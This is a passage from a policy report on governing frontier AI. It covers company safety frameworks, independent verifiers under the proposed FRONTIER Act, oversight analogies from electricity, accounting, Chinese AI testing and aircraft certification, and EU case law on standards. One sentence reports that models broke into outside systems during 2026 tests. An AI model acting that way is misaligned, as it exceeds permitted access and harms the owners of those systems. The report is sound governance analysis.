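| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 | 18 |
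| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The median company scored 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

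The leading companies scored higher on testing than on defining acceptable risk. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for explaining how it draws out a model's abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75, though five companies scored zero. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. None combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept, or documented how it had set its limit. They also set no numerical targets for their safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for users trying to get around them.

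Better science would help with some of this, but companies also have a reason to avoid publishing a number for the risk they accept. If a developer announced that it accepted a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of mass deaths, opponents would quote the figure at once, as would lawyers after any accident.

The scores measure documents, so a company with good unwritten practices would do badly, and one that set a clear but far too lenient threshold could do well. Rankings also depend on what is measured. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind on these scores, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

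### Companies can rewrite their own terms

xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly designed, or merely inconvenient, and outsiders can't tell which. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened without a clear justification.

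Anthropic's policy, which scored highest, also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. This is reasonable for one company on its own, but if every developer has such a clause, one careless competitor could give all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards.

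SaferAI scored Anthropic's voluntary policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with a new version in February 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. SaferAI scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the framework. A company with two such documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that the law does not enforce.

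SB 53 gives developers a reason to make weaker commitments, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. A cautious lawyer would replace "will" with "may" wherever possible. Developers must publish material changes, so outsiders can see when a company weakens its framework, but they cannot see whether it considered a stronger promise and never made it.

### Industry bodies as authors of best practice

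SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. Neither specifies who decides what the consensus is. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes reports on subjects such as capability testing, and in 2024 it described the common elements of companies' safety frameworks.

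This is somewhat circular, because companies write frameworks, their own association describes what the frameworks have in common, and the companies can then cite that description as best practice. The process can still spread sound test methods quickly, since rival developers otherwise have little reason to share what they learn. It is much less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the member companies have no developed practice to share and all gain from a permissive answer.

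### Licensing private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed instead that the government license several private regulators. Each company would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could develop new tools, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

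Hadfield and Freedman present independent verification organisations (IVOs) as a version of this idea in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. An IVO is a government-licensed private body that checks whether a developer manages risk adequately. The government would define the outcomes it wants, for instance on biological risk or child safety. The verifiers would design and run the tests, and the government could withdraw their licences.

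Ball's 2025 proposal is a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies to write their own safety and security standards and audit each member company once a year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) when a customer misused its model to harm someone. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not pay for frauds that callers commit. The protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, and a developer would lose it if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that without such a scheme, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real AI safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived.

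Ball also suggests weaker rewards, such as limiting the protection to incidents causing less than $500 million of property damage. Legislators could also have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. An Ohio bill does this, according to Hadfield and Freedman. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models, and gave the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits.

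### Two private checks in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to review whether it had complied with its own framework. The auditor would not need a licence, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, and then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

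Such a review would catch broken promises but could do little about weak ones. If a framework committed the developer only to "consider" pausing a dangerous project, the auditor would have to approve a developer that considered a pause and then carried on.

For that reason the bill would also require the very largest developers to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. Congress would set the general test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods in a plan, which the Under Secretary could approve only after finding every element adequate and the IVO independent of the AI industry.

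The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate changes after seeing the findings. The developer would have 14 days to explain what corrections it had made or planned, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether those corrections were enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

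The July bill has a gap between those two situations. It would penalise a developer that failed to respond to a verifier's recommendations or misrepresented its response, but not one that openly declined to follow them. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the verifier model, welcomed the bill but asked for more government power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent. The corrective orders in the November revision would provide some of that power.

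### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to prefer one that finds few faults. Ball's main safeguard is to make choosing a lenient verifier risky. If a lax verifier let one client cause serious harm, the commission could revoke the verifier's licence, and all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would therefore avoid verifiers with a reputation for leniency.

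This gives companies a good reason to watch one another's verifiers, but the penalty might be too severe to use. If one body had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. A commission would hesitate to revoke the licence except after a disaster.

The FRONTIER Act puts the pressure on the verifier instead. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier can avoid this by showing that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was to blame for not making it, which gives the verifier a strong reason to report faults. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, lost independence and obsolete methods. After a revocation, the developer would have to find another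 verifier but would lose no legal protection, because the bill gives it none.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes verifiers in such a market as "accountable for real-world outcomes". Catastrophes are too rare for this accountability to discipline verifiers much. A verifier that approved models with a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Its record would then look the same as that of a verifier that had insisted on a far lower risk. The Under Secretary would have to detect leniency in other ways, such as studying smaller incidents or using the bill's power to order a fresh assessment that tries to reproduce the verifier's findings. This work again requires expert staff in government.

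Lawsuits would add little accountability. The bill would shield a licensed verifier from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one judgment could bankrupt them. But with this protection, a careless verifier would have little to lose except its licence.

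### Dependence on clients

Developers would also be the verifiers' customers. Only the very largest developers would need an IVO, so a verifier might have just two or three such clients, and losing one could seriously hurt its business. The July bill bans fees that depend on the result for compliance auditors but not for IVOs, whose judgments matter more. It also doesn't limit how often a developer may change its IVO.

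The Under Secretary could fill both gaps through the regulations the bill requires on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on verifiers' independence. Ball, who expects private regulators to recruit some of their experts from AI companies, suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping recent industry employees off governing boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These measures address personal ties, but an organisation could still worry about losing its largest customer.

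A regulator could stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers by assigning a verifier to each developer and collecting the fee itself. But verifiers would then have no incentive to compete for clients by working faster or inventing better tests, and that competition is the main reason for having a market.

The verifier also needs reliable evidence. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill would give verifiers access to existing records and require both the developer and the verifier to keep each assessment report for at least five years. It does not specify what a developer must write down while deciding whether to release a model, so a verifier could have to rely on explanations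 the company wrote afterwards. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI comparison had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

### The public's share in the decision

Critics can also object that licensed verifiers would make decisions for the public without giving it a say. Hadfield and Freedman reply that only government has the democratic authority to choose values for everyone, so it, rather than companies, should set the outcomes and grant the licences. Private verifiers should use the technical knowledge that governments lack to work out how to measure success. They cite US stockbroking, where FINRA, a private body, regulates thousands of firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

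The reply is persuasive when the government sets a specific target, such as a maximum emission level. The FRONTIER Act's test is far vaguer, so one verifier could accept a risk that another would reject, and a developer could choose between them. Unless the Under Secretary narrowed the test by regulation, private firms would make the kind of value judgment that Hadfield and Freedman reserve for government. The public could comment on the licensing regulations, but the bill does not require consultation on each verifier's plan, which would contain the benchmarks.

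The objection applies more strongly to Ball's version. To prevent political interference, Ball would deny the commission broad rule-making power and have it review applicants mainly for technical competence. That would make sense if the private bodies only chose test methods, but they would also set the standard of care that determines whether an injured person can sue.

### Who promotes the model

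Fathom says that it developed and championed independent verification for AI, and it works with legislators to put the idea into law. It takes money from philanthropists but not from corporations, so it does not rely financially on the companies that verifiers would check, though its reputation depends on independent verification succeeding. Its co-founder, Freedman, wrote the reply on democratic legitimacy with Hadfield, and Ball was a Fathom fellow when his proposal appeared. Clark's company is one that verifiers would oversee. Some of the main arguments for licensed verifiers therefore come from a small, connected group, which makes independent criticism of the details more valuable.

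AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, has also supported the FRONTIER Act. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI's US policy director, Nat Purser, who had concerns about an earlier draft, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. The FRONTIER Act would benefit prospective verifiers most, since it would require the richest AI companies to buy their services, while developers would gain most from the versions that limit lawsuits.

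## How the state supervises drafting bodies in other industries and in China

Licensed AI verifiers exist mainly in bills, but other industries have for decades relied on outsiders to fill gaps in public rules. The amount of control the state keeps varies. The US securities regulator recognises accounting rules that a private board writes, and seldom overrides them. The US electricity regulator must approve each technical standard before it becomes binding. In China, the drafting committee is part of the state. In US aviation, the government writes the safety rules but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking.

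### How electricity standards became mandatory

For years, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry organisation, wrote voluntary standards for running the power grid. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in Ontario and the Midwest and Northeast of the United States. A joint US-Canadian task force found that several organisations had caused it by violating NERC's policies and standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that supervises NERC, says in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) that the blackout helped persuade Congress to make such standards compulsory in 2005.

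The law, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. That organisation must be independent of the companies that own, run and use the grid, but must give them and other interested groups fair representation in choosing its directors. It must give public notice of its drafts, take comments and balance the interests involved. Electricity users pay for it through dues and fees.

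FERC may approve a standard if it finds the standard "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves of a standard, it must send it back to NERC and cannot rewrite the text itself. It can also order NERC to submit a new or modified standard on "a specific matter". *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* describes a dispute over how detailed these orders may be, since a detailed enough order would amount to writing the standard.

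Approved standards bind every owner, operator and user of the main grid, and violations can cost up to $1 million a day. NERC can impose penalties after a hearing, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can impose its own. FERC can also take action against NERC and must approve any change to NERC's internal rules.

NERC submitted 107 standards in 2006. In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of them but ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83. It reasoned that most utilities already followed the standards voluntarily, and that rejecting the flawed ones would leave nothing in force while NERC improved them. FERC left the other 24 pending, mainly because they were "fill-in-the-blank" standards that told regional organisations to write the missing criteria.

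Some companies objected that phrases such as "as soon as possible" were too vague to justify fines. FERC replied that a standard need not describe every possible violation, and that "clarity should not be confused with certainty". It also worried that companies would treat a penalty as a cost of doing business if they knew the exact amount in advance.

Alcoa, an aluminium producer, raised the more basic objection that nobody had defined how reliable the grid should be. FERC had already told NERC to work out a definition with interested groups, but it refused to delay the standards until that was finished. This was reasonable because engineers already knew many of the grid's physical limits, such as how hot a line could safely get, and the standards could require utilities to respect those limits without an agreed target for overall reliability.

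FERC also worried that industry votes might produce weak standards. It said a standard must do more than reflect the "lowest common denominator", and ordered NERC to report on its voting results every quarter for three years. FERC wanted to know, for example, whether members had rejected a standard and then passed a weaker version.

### The standard that FERC sent back

Grid planners must show that the system can lose any single part, such as a transformer, without a planned cut in customers' power. A footnote to one standard allowed exceptions, and in 2007 FERC told NERC to clarify it. The version NERC submitted in March 2011 let planners rely on such cuts if they documented the decision, considered alternatives and put the plan through "an open and transparent stakeholder process". NERC's drafters had considered limiting the size of these cuts, but they found no data to support a single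 figure and thought any number would look arbitrary.

FERC rejected the footnote in April 2012 as "vague" and "unenforceable". Its *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2012) explains that enforcement staff could have checked only whether a consultation had taken place, and would have had no criteria for judging whether the planner's decision was justified. A planner whose system failed the test could have used the footnote to avoid strengthening it.

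NERC responded in February 2013 with numerical limits on the exception. A US planner could not plan to cut off more than 75 megawatts. To plan a cut of more than 25 megawatts, it also had to make sure that local regulators did not object, and NERC would check for harm to the wider grid. NERC took these figures from a survey of how the industry had used the existing exception, according to FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013). The largest planned cut in the survey was about 75 megawatts, and the average was about 25.

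The cap made the exception enforceable, because an inspector can compare a planned cut with a limit. But it matched the largest cut anyone already planned, so it prevented larger cuts without testing whether existing plans were good enough. FERC approved the revised standard in October 2013, more than six years after asking for the clarification, and ordered another change.

Other work was delayed too. In 2013, more than 150 of FERC's instructions to NERC were still outstanding, and FERC withdrew 41 of them to make the work more efficient. A regulator can block a draft by sending it back, but doing so cannot make a consensus body finish quickly.

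NERC has recently worked much faster on a narrow task. In July 2026, FERC ordered it to file standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposal passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. It would cover sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted the proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The four months from order to filing is much less than the three years that European standards bodies took to produce their first AI Act standard, although NERC's proposed rules concern the sites' effect on the grid, not the AI they run.

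### Accounting rules and the fight over stock options

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had the power since 1934 to decide how public companies report their finances. It has mostly left the details to private bodies, and since 1973 to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The board's seven members must cut their ties with former employers. They publish drafts, take comments and decide by majority vote. Unlike FERC, the SEC does not have to approve each rule, but it can override one, and did so in 1978 over accounting by oil and gas companies.

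The board once depended partly on contributions from accounting firms and the companies that had to follow its rules. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced these contributions with a compulsory annual fee on public companies, based on their market value. A company that dislikes a rule can therefore no longer respond by withholding money. The act also set conditions that a private body must meet before the SEC can recognise its rules, and the SEC reviews the board's budget every year.

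The board also faced pressure from industry and Congress. In 1993 it proposed that companies treat the stock options they gave to employees as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Technology companies, which paid their staff heavily in options, lobbied against the plan. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to drop it. Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill that would have made every new accounting rule depend on a vote by the SEC. The board gave way and in 1995 let companies disclose the cost in a footnote instead. It required them to count options as an expense only in 2004, after Enron and other scandals had changed the politics.

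A compulsory fee could not have prevented this defeat, because the threat came from Congress. The senators had a much better democratic claim to decide the matter than the board's seven accountants, so this was not simply political interference in a technical question. The board later returned to its original view anyway. An AI standards body that proposed a strict limit on catastrophic risk could expect a similar campaign from developers, and secure funding would protect it from only some of their methods.

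### China's numerical tests

In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, together with other agencies, issued interim rules for generative AI services offered to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the cybersecurity committee of the state's Standardization Administration, supplies the detail. In early 2024 it released a document that SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes as setting a clear standard for the assessment.

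TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set numerical pass marks. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It had to test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. It also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and had to test the model on at least 300 from each group. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer, which prevented a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

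A national standard replaced the technical document as the main reference in November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 90 per cent mark. It also bars providers from using a training data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, reports that the sample sizes and the 95 per cent refusal mark are also unchanged. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the vendor points out that it becomes compulsory in practice when regulators use it to decide whether a service may operate.

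The organisations that drafted the standard include AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, as well as universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies supply expertise, but state bodies issue and apply the text. This avoids the arguments that FERC and NERC have over who has the final say. It also means that a provider has no separate drafting body to appeal to if it thinks the regulator has misread the standard.

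These numbers are much more precise than anything in the EU code, but they mostly measure what a model writes, such as banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They do not measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. A 90 per cent pass mark would also make little sense for that purpose. If a model gave catastrophic help in one in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 questions would find no failure about nine times in ten (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90).

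The pass rate may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the provider uses the same bank for its official assessment, the model may score well only because it has learned those questions. The Georgetown University researchers who published the English translation doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced, given the intense competition between Chinese developers.

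TC260 deals with more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The revised version covers loss of control over AI and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance and has no pass marks like those for generated content.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes going further. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down. The report does not state official policy or specify the thresholds. At least seven names are listed both as contributors to the report and as drafters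 of the 2025 standard, so some of the people who could turn the idea into a technical standard have already worked on the idea.

### What Boeing's employees certified

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft and decides whether a new model may fly. It has never had enough specialists to check every part of every design, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. Boeing selected and paid the people who did this for the 737 MAX.

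The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and had been too little involved to assess it independently. In its final report, in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that some of Boeing's authorised employees had known about safety problems but had not told the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that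 the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the system itself was flawed.

Congress kept the delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and assign them FAA advisers. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face penalties. Before the FAA can delegate a decision about a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

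These changes address the right problem, but they leave the employees on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference but that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

### Nine auditing regimes compared

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examine whether the company itself, a private firm or the state should do the checking. They compared nine existing auditing systems, using "audit" broadly to include testing and monitoring. To select them, they started with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept those where patent filings suggested rapid innovation, and chose a typical product or security system in each.

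Eight of the cases are American: aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the monitoring of financial products, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, government contractors and the power grid. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

For each case, they estimated how uncertain and severe the risks were, how much the public cared, how concentrated the industry was, and how costly, sensitive and specialised the checking was. They compared these estimates with how much of the work public bodies did. Public bodies tended to do more where the risks were serious and uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and expensive to verify, and a few companies dominated the market. Their role was large in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, and much smaller for radio devices, which are numerous and far less dangerous.

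Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, only a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints should do it. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them up. A large number of audits favours private firms, unless the work requires sensitive information.
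3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits the first two answers.

Applying the steps to advanced AI divides the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies should take part directly in the most dangerous tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings or use information that could help an attacker. Private firms could check companies' management and most of their security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to a model. A public body would accredit these firms and penalise poor work.

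Stein and colleagues estimate that the public body would also need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, many of them technical specialists. They scaled their estimate to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and it may now be too low because the industry has grown a great deal since. The EU's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when enforcement began.

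Their advice is plausible, but the nine cases support it only indirectly. The study describes who does the checking in each industry but does not measure how well the checking works. It assumes that a system is effective when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. Some of the measurements are also crude. For example, the study uses the number of Google News results to measure public concern, and salaries to measure how rare an auditor's skills are.

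An agency can have the final say on a product and still depend on the manufacturer for information about it. The study counts aviation as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved, yet the FAA did not understand the system that brought down two aircraft. Stein and colleagues partly recognise this problem, since they recommend that public bodies have a legal right to information from both companies and auditors.

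They also did not decide how critical advanced AI was, because in 2024 experts still disagreed widely about its risks. In 2026, models broke into outside systems during tests, which makes it harder to treat such audits as routine.

### What carries over to frontier AI

FERC's reason for rejecting the 2011 footnote applies closely to company safety frameworks. Developers set their own thresholds under California's SB 53, so an official enforcing the law faces the same problem. A regulator with FERC's powers could send a vague rule on thresholds back to its drafters and demand criteria.

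NERC's solution would be harder to copy. It surveyed utilities' practices and set the cap at the highest figure. AI developers' definitions of severe harm differ at least tenfold, so a cap based on the most permissive company's definition would allow almost everything. NERC's figures also described planned power cuts, which planners can count and whose effects they understand. No comparable record shows how many disasters a given capability threshold would prevent.

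FERC's decision to approve imperfect standards and order improvements is easier to transfer to AI. Frontier developers already test their models, much as utilities already followed NERC's voluntary standards. A regulator could make the best existing test method compulsory and require its drafters to fix known faults by a set date. The EU instead postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems when the technical standards were late. However, FERC's approach works only if a usable draft exists, and FERC left the "fill-in-the-blank" standards voluntary.

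It would also be hard to give an AI standards body the independence that the electricity law requires. NERC can balance large utilities against small ones, and producers against customers. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they employ many of the people who know how to test them. A compulsory fee like the one that funds FASB could pay for independent staff, but they would still need access to the developers' models and unpublished results.

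Reforms like those made after the 737 MAX could protect employees who test models inside AI companies. Similar rules could require developers to disclose test results to a regulator and penalize managers who press staff to change a finding. It would be harder to copy the rule that the FAA must examine critical features before delegating decisions about them. An aircraft maker knows when it has added a new flight-control system, but an AI model can develop a dangerous ability that nobody designed. A regulator would have to test the whole model to know which work it could safely delegate.

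## What courts allow and how they review the rules that result

A legislature may lack the legal power to let a body fill a gap, even if that body is a sensible choice. Courts in the EU and the United States limit how much discretion lawmakers can delegate, particularly to private bodies, and decide who may challenge the resulting rules. The EU's limits on delegation are formally stricter than the US limits, but a person harmed by a weak EU rule will usually struggle to get a court to review it.

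### How much discretion the EU can delegate

The main EU limit comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, oversaw a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal, and left two bodies under Belgian private law to run it. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, sued when the High Authority ordered it to pay a sum that these bodies had calculated.

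The Court of Justice annulled the order. It held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if courts can check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the other body would then be making policy choices that belong to the institution. Running a test that the Commission had specified would count as a clearly defined executive power, but deciding how much bias a hiring tool may show looks much more like a policy choice.

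The Court allowed more discretion in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). EU legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) an emergency power to ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The UK argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consult other bodies first, and its measures were temporary. Unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, ESMA was a public agency created by legislators.

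The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission is not delegating to an outside body when the Office judges a provider's risk tiers. The ESMA ruling suggests that legislators would have to attach fairly specific conditions if the EU moved that work to a separate agency.

CEN and CENELEC are private, which makes their position harder to defend under *Meroni*. The Court has not directly decided whether the *Meroni* limit applies to harmonised standards. Critics can argue that a committee choosing an acceptable level of bias exercises the discretion that the Court denied to private bodies. Defenders can answer that harmonised standards are voluntary and gain legal effect only when the Commission cites them.

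A 2024 ruling on a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular, supports the defenders. An EU agency drew up the plan for dealing with the bank, and the Commission endorsed it. The Court held that the endorsement gave the plan its legal force, so a challenge had to target the Commission's decision. But this reasoning depends on the Commission exercising real judgment. The Commission has told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the legal objectives are met, and a challenger would quote that to argue that its judgment is too limited for the ruling to apply.

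### Harmonised standards as part of EU law

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose from cracks in a Dublin youth centre, caused by crushed stone under the floors that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder paid more than €1.5 million for repairs and sued the stone's supplier. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that court could interpret the standard.

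The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference that gave it legal effect. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not settle the contract claim, which still depended on whether the stone was good enough to sell under Irish law.

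A national judge who is unsure what a clause of EN 18286 requires can therefore ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. The Court did not decide whether it could also declare a harmonised standard invalid.

Companies had already gained another way to challenge private rule-makers in *Fra.bo* (2012). A German certification body had withdrawn its approval of an Italian firm's copper pipe fittings. The Court held that EU rules on the free movement of goods bound the private body, because German law treated products it approved as compliant. A software company shut out of a market might use this ruling, but it would not help a person harmed by a lax standard, since free-movement rules protect trade.

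### Access to technical standards

People cannot easily challenge a rule they cannot read, and standards bodies have traditionally charged for their documents. *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned an EU directive that caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette emissions and requires laboratories to measure them by methods in ISO standards. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking objected that smokers cover part of the filter when they hold a cigarette, so they inhale more than the machines record. In 2018 it asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the caps properly. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice.

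The Court accepted that a directive can refer to a technical standard without reproducing it. But it held that such a standard binds the general public only if the EU has published it in the Official Journal. An unpublished standard may still bind manufacturers, who can obtain the text through national standards bodies.

The Rotterdam court then ruled that the ISO methods did not bind the foundation and that they conflicted with the directive. An appeal brought the dispute back to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. In April 2026 the court held that the public must have free access to the standards and that the EU must pay for it, according to the court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). The foundation still lost on the measurement methods, because it had been able to read the official text. The court's judgment, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit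 and Others* (2026), prevents people with such access from insisting on other methods merely because the standards are missing from the Official Journal.

For AI systems, access to the standards should have fewer drawbacks for critics. The tobacco directive made the ISO methods compulsory, while harmonised standards under the AI Act are voluntary and create only a presumption that a system complies. A critic who has read a standard can still bring other evidence that a system breaks the law.

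In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, on toy safety and on the nickel that products may release. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law, as Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews.

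The ruling affects how standard-setting is funded. *Is it really all about the money?*, a case note on the judgment, notes that European standards bodies hold the copyright in their documents and rely on sales to fund their work. National bodies have since set up platforms to give people access, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*. But CEN and CENELEC (2026) stress that the Court has left copyright untouched, so people who have a right to read a standard may not be allowed to republish it.

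ISO and IEC have gone to court to resist disclosure of their own documents. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists three of their arguments: that the Commission failed to consult them, did not assess whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and ignored possible damage to international relations. There was no public report of a ruling as of early December 2026. The April judgment weakens the second argument, since the Court required free access to ISO standards that an EU law refers to. It does not address the complaint about consultation, which could succeed even if the public eventually gets the documents.

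EN 18286 is a European text, so public access to it does not depend on this case. The outcome will matter more for AI standards that CEN and CENELEC adopt from ISO and IEC.

### A worked example: the rejected job applicant

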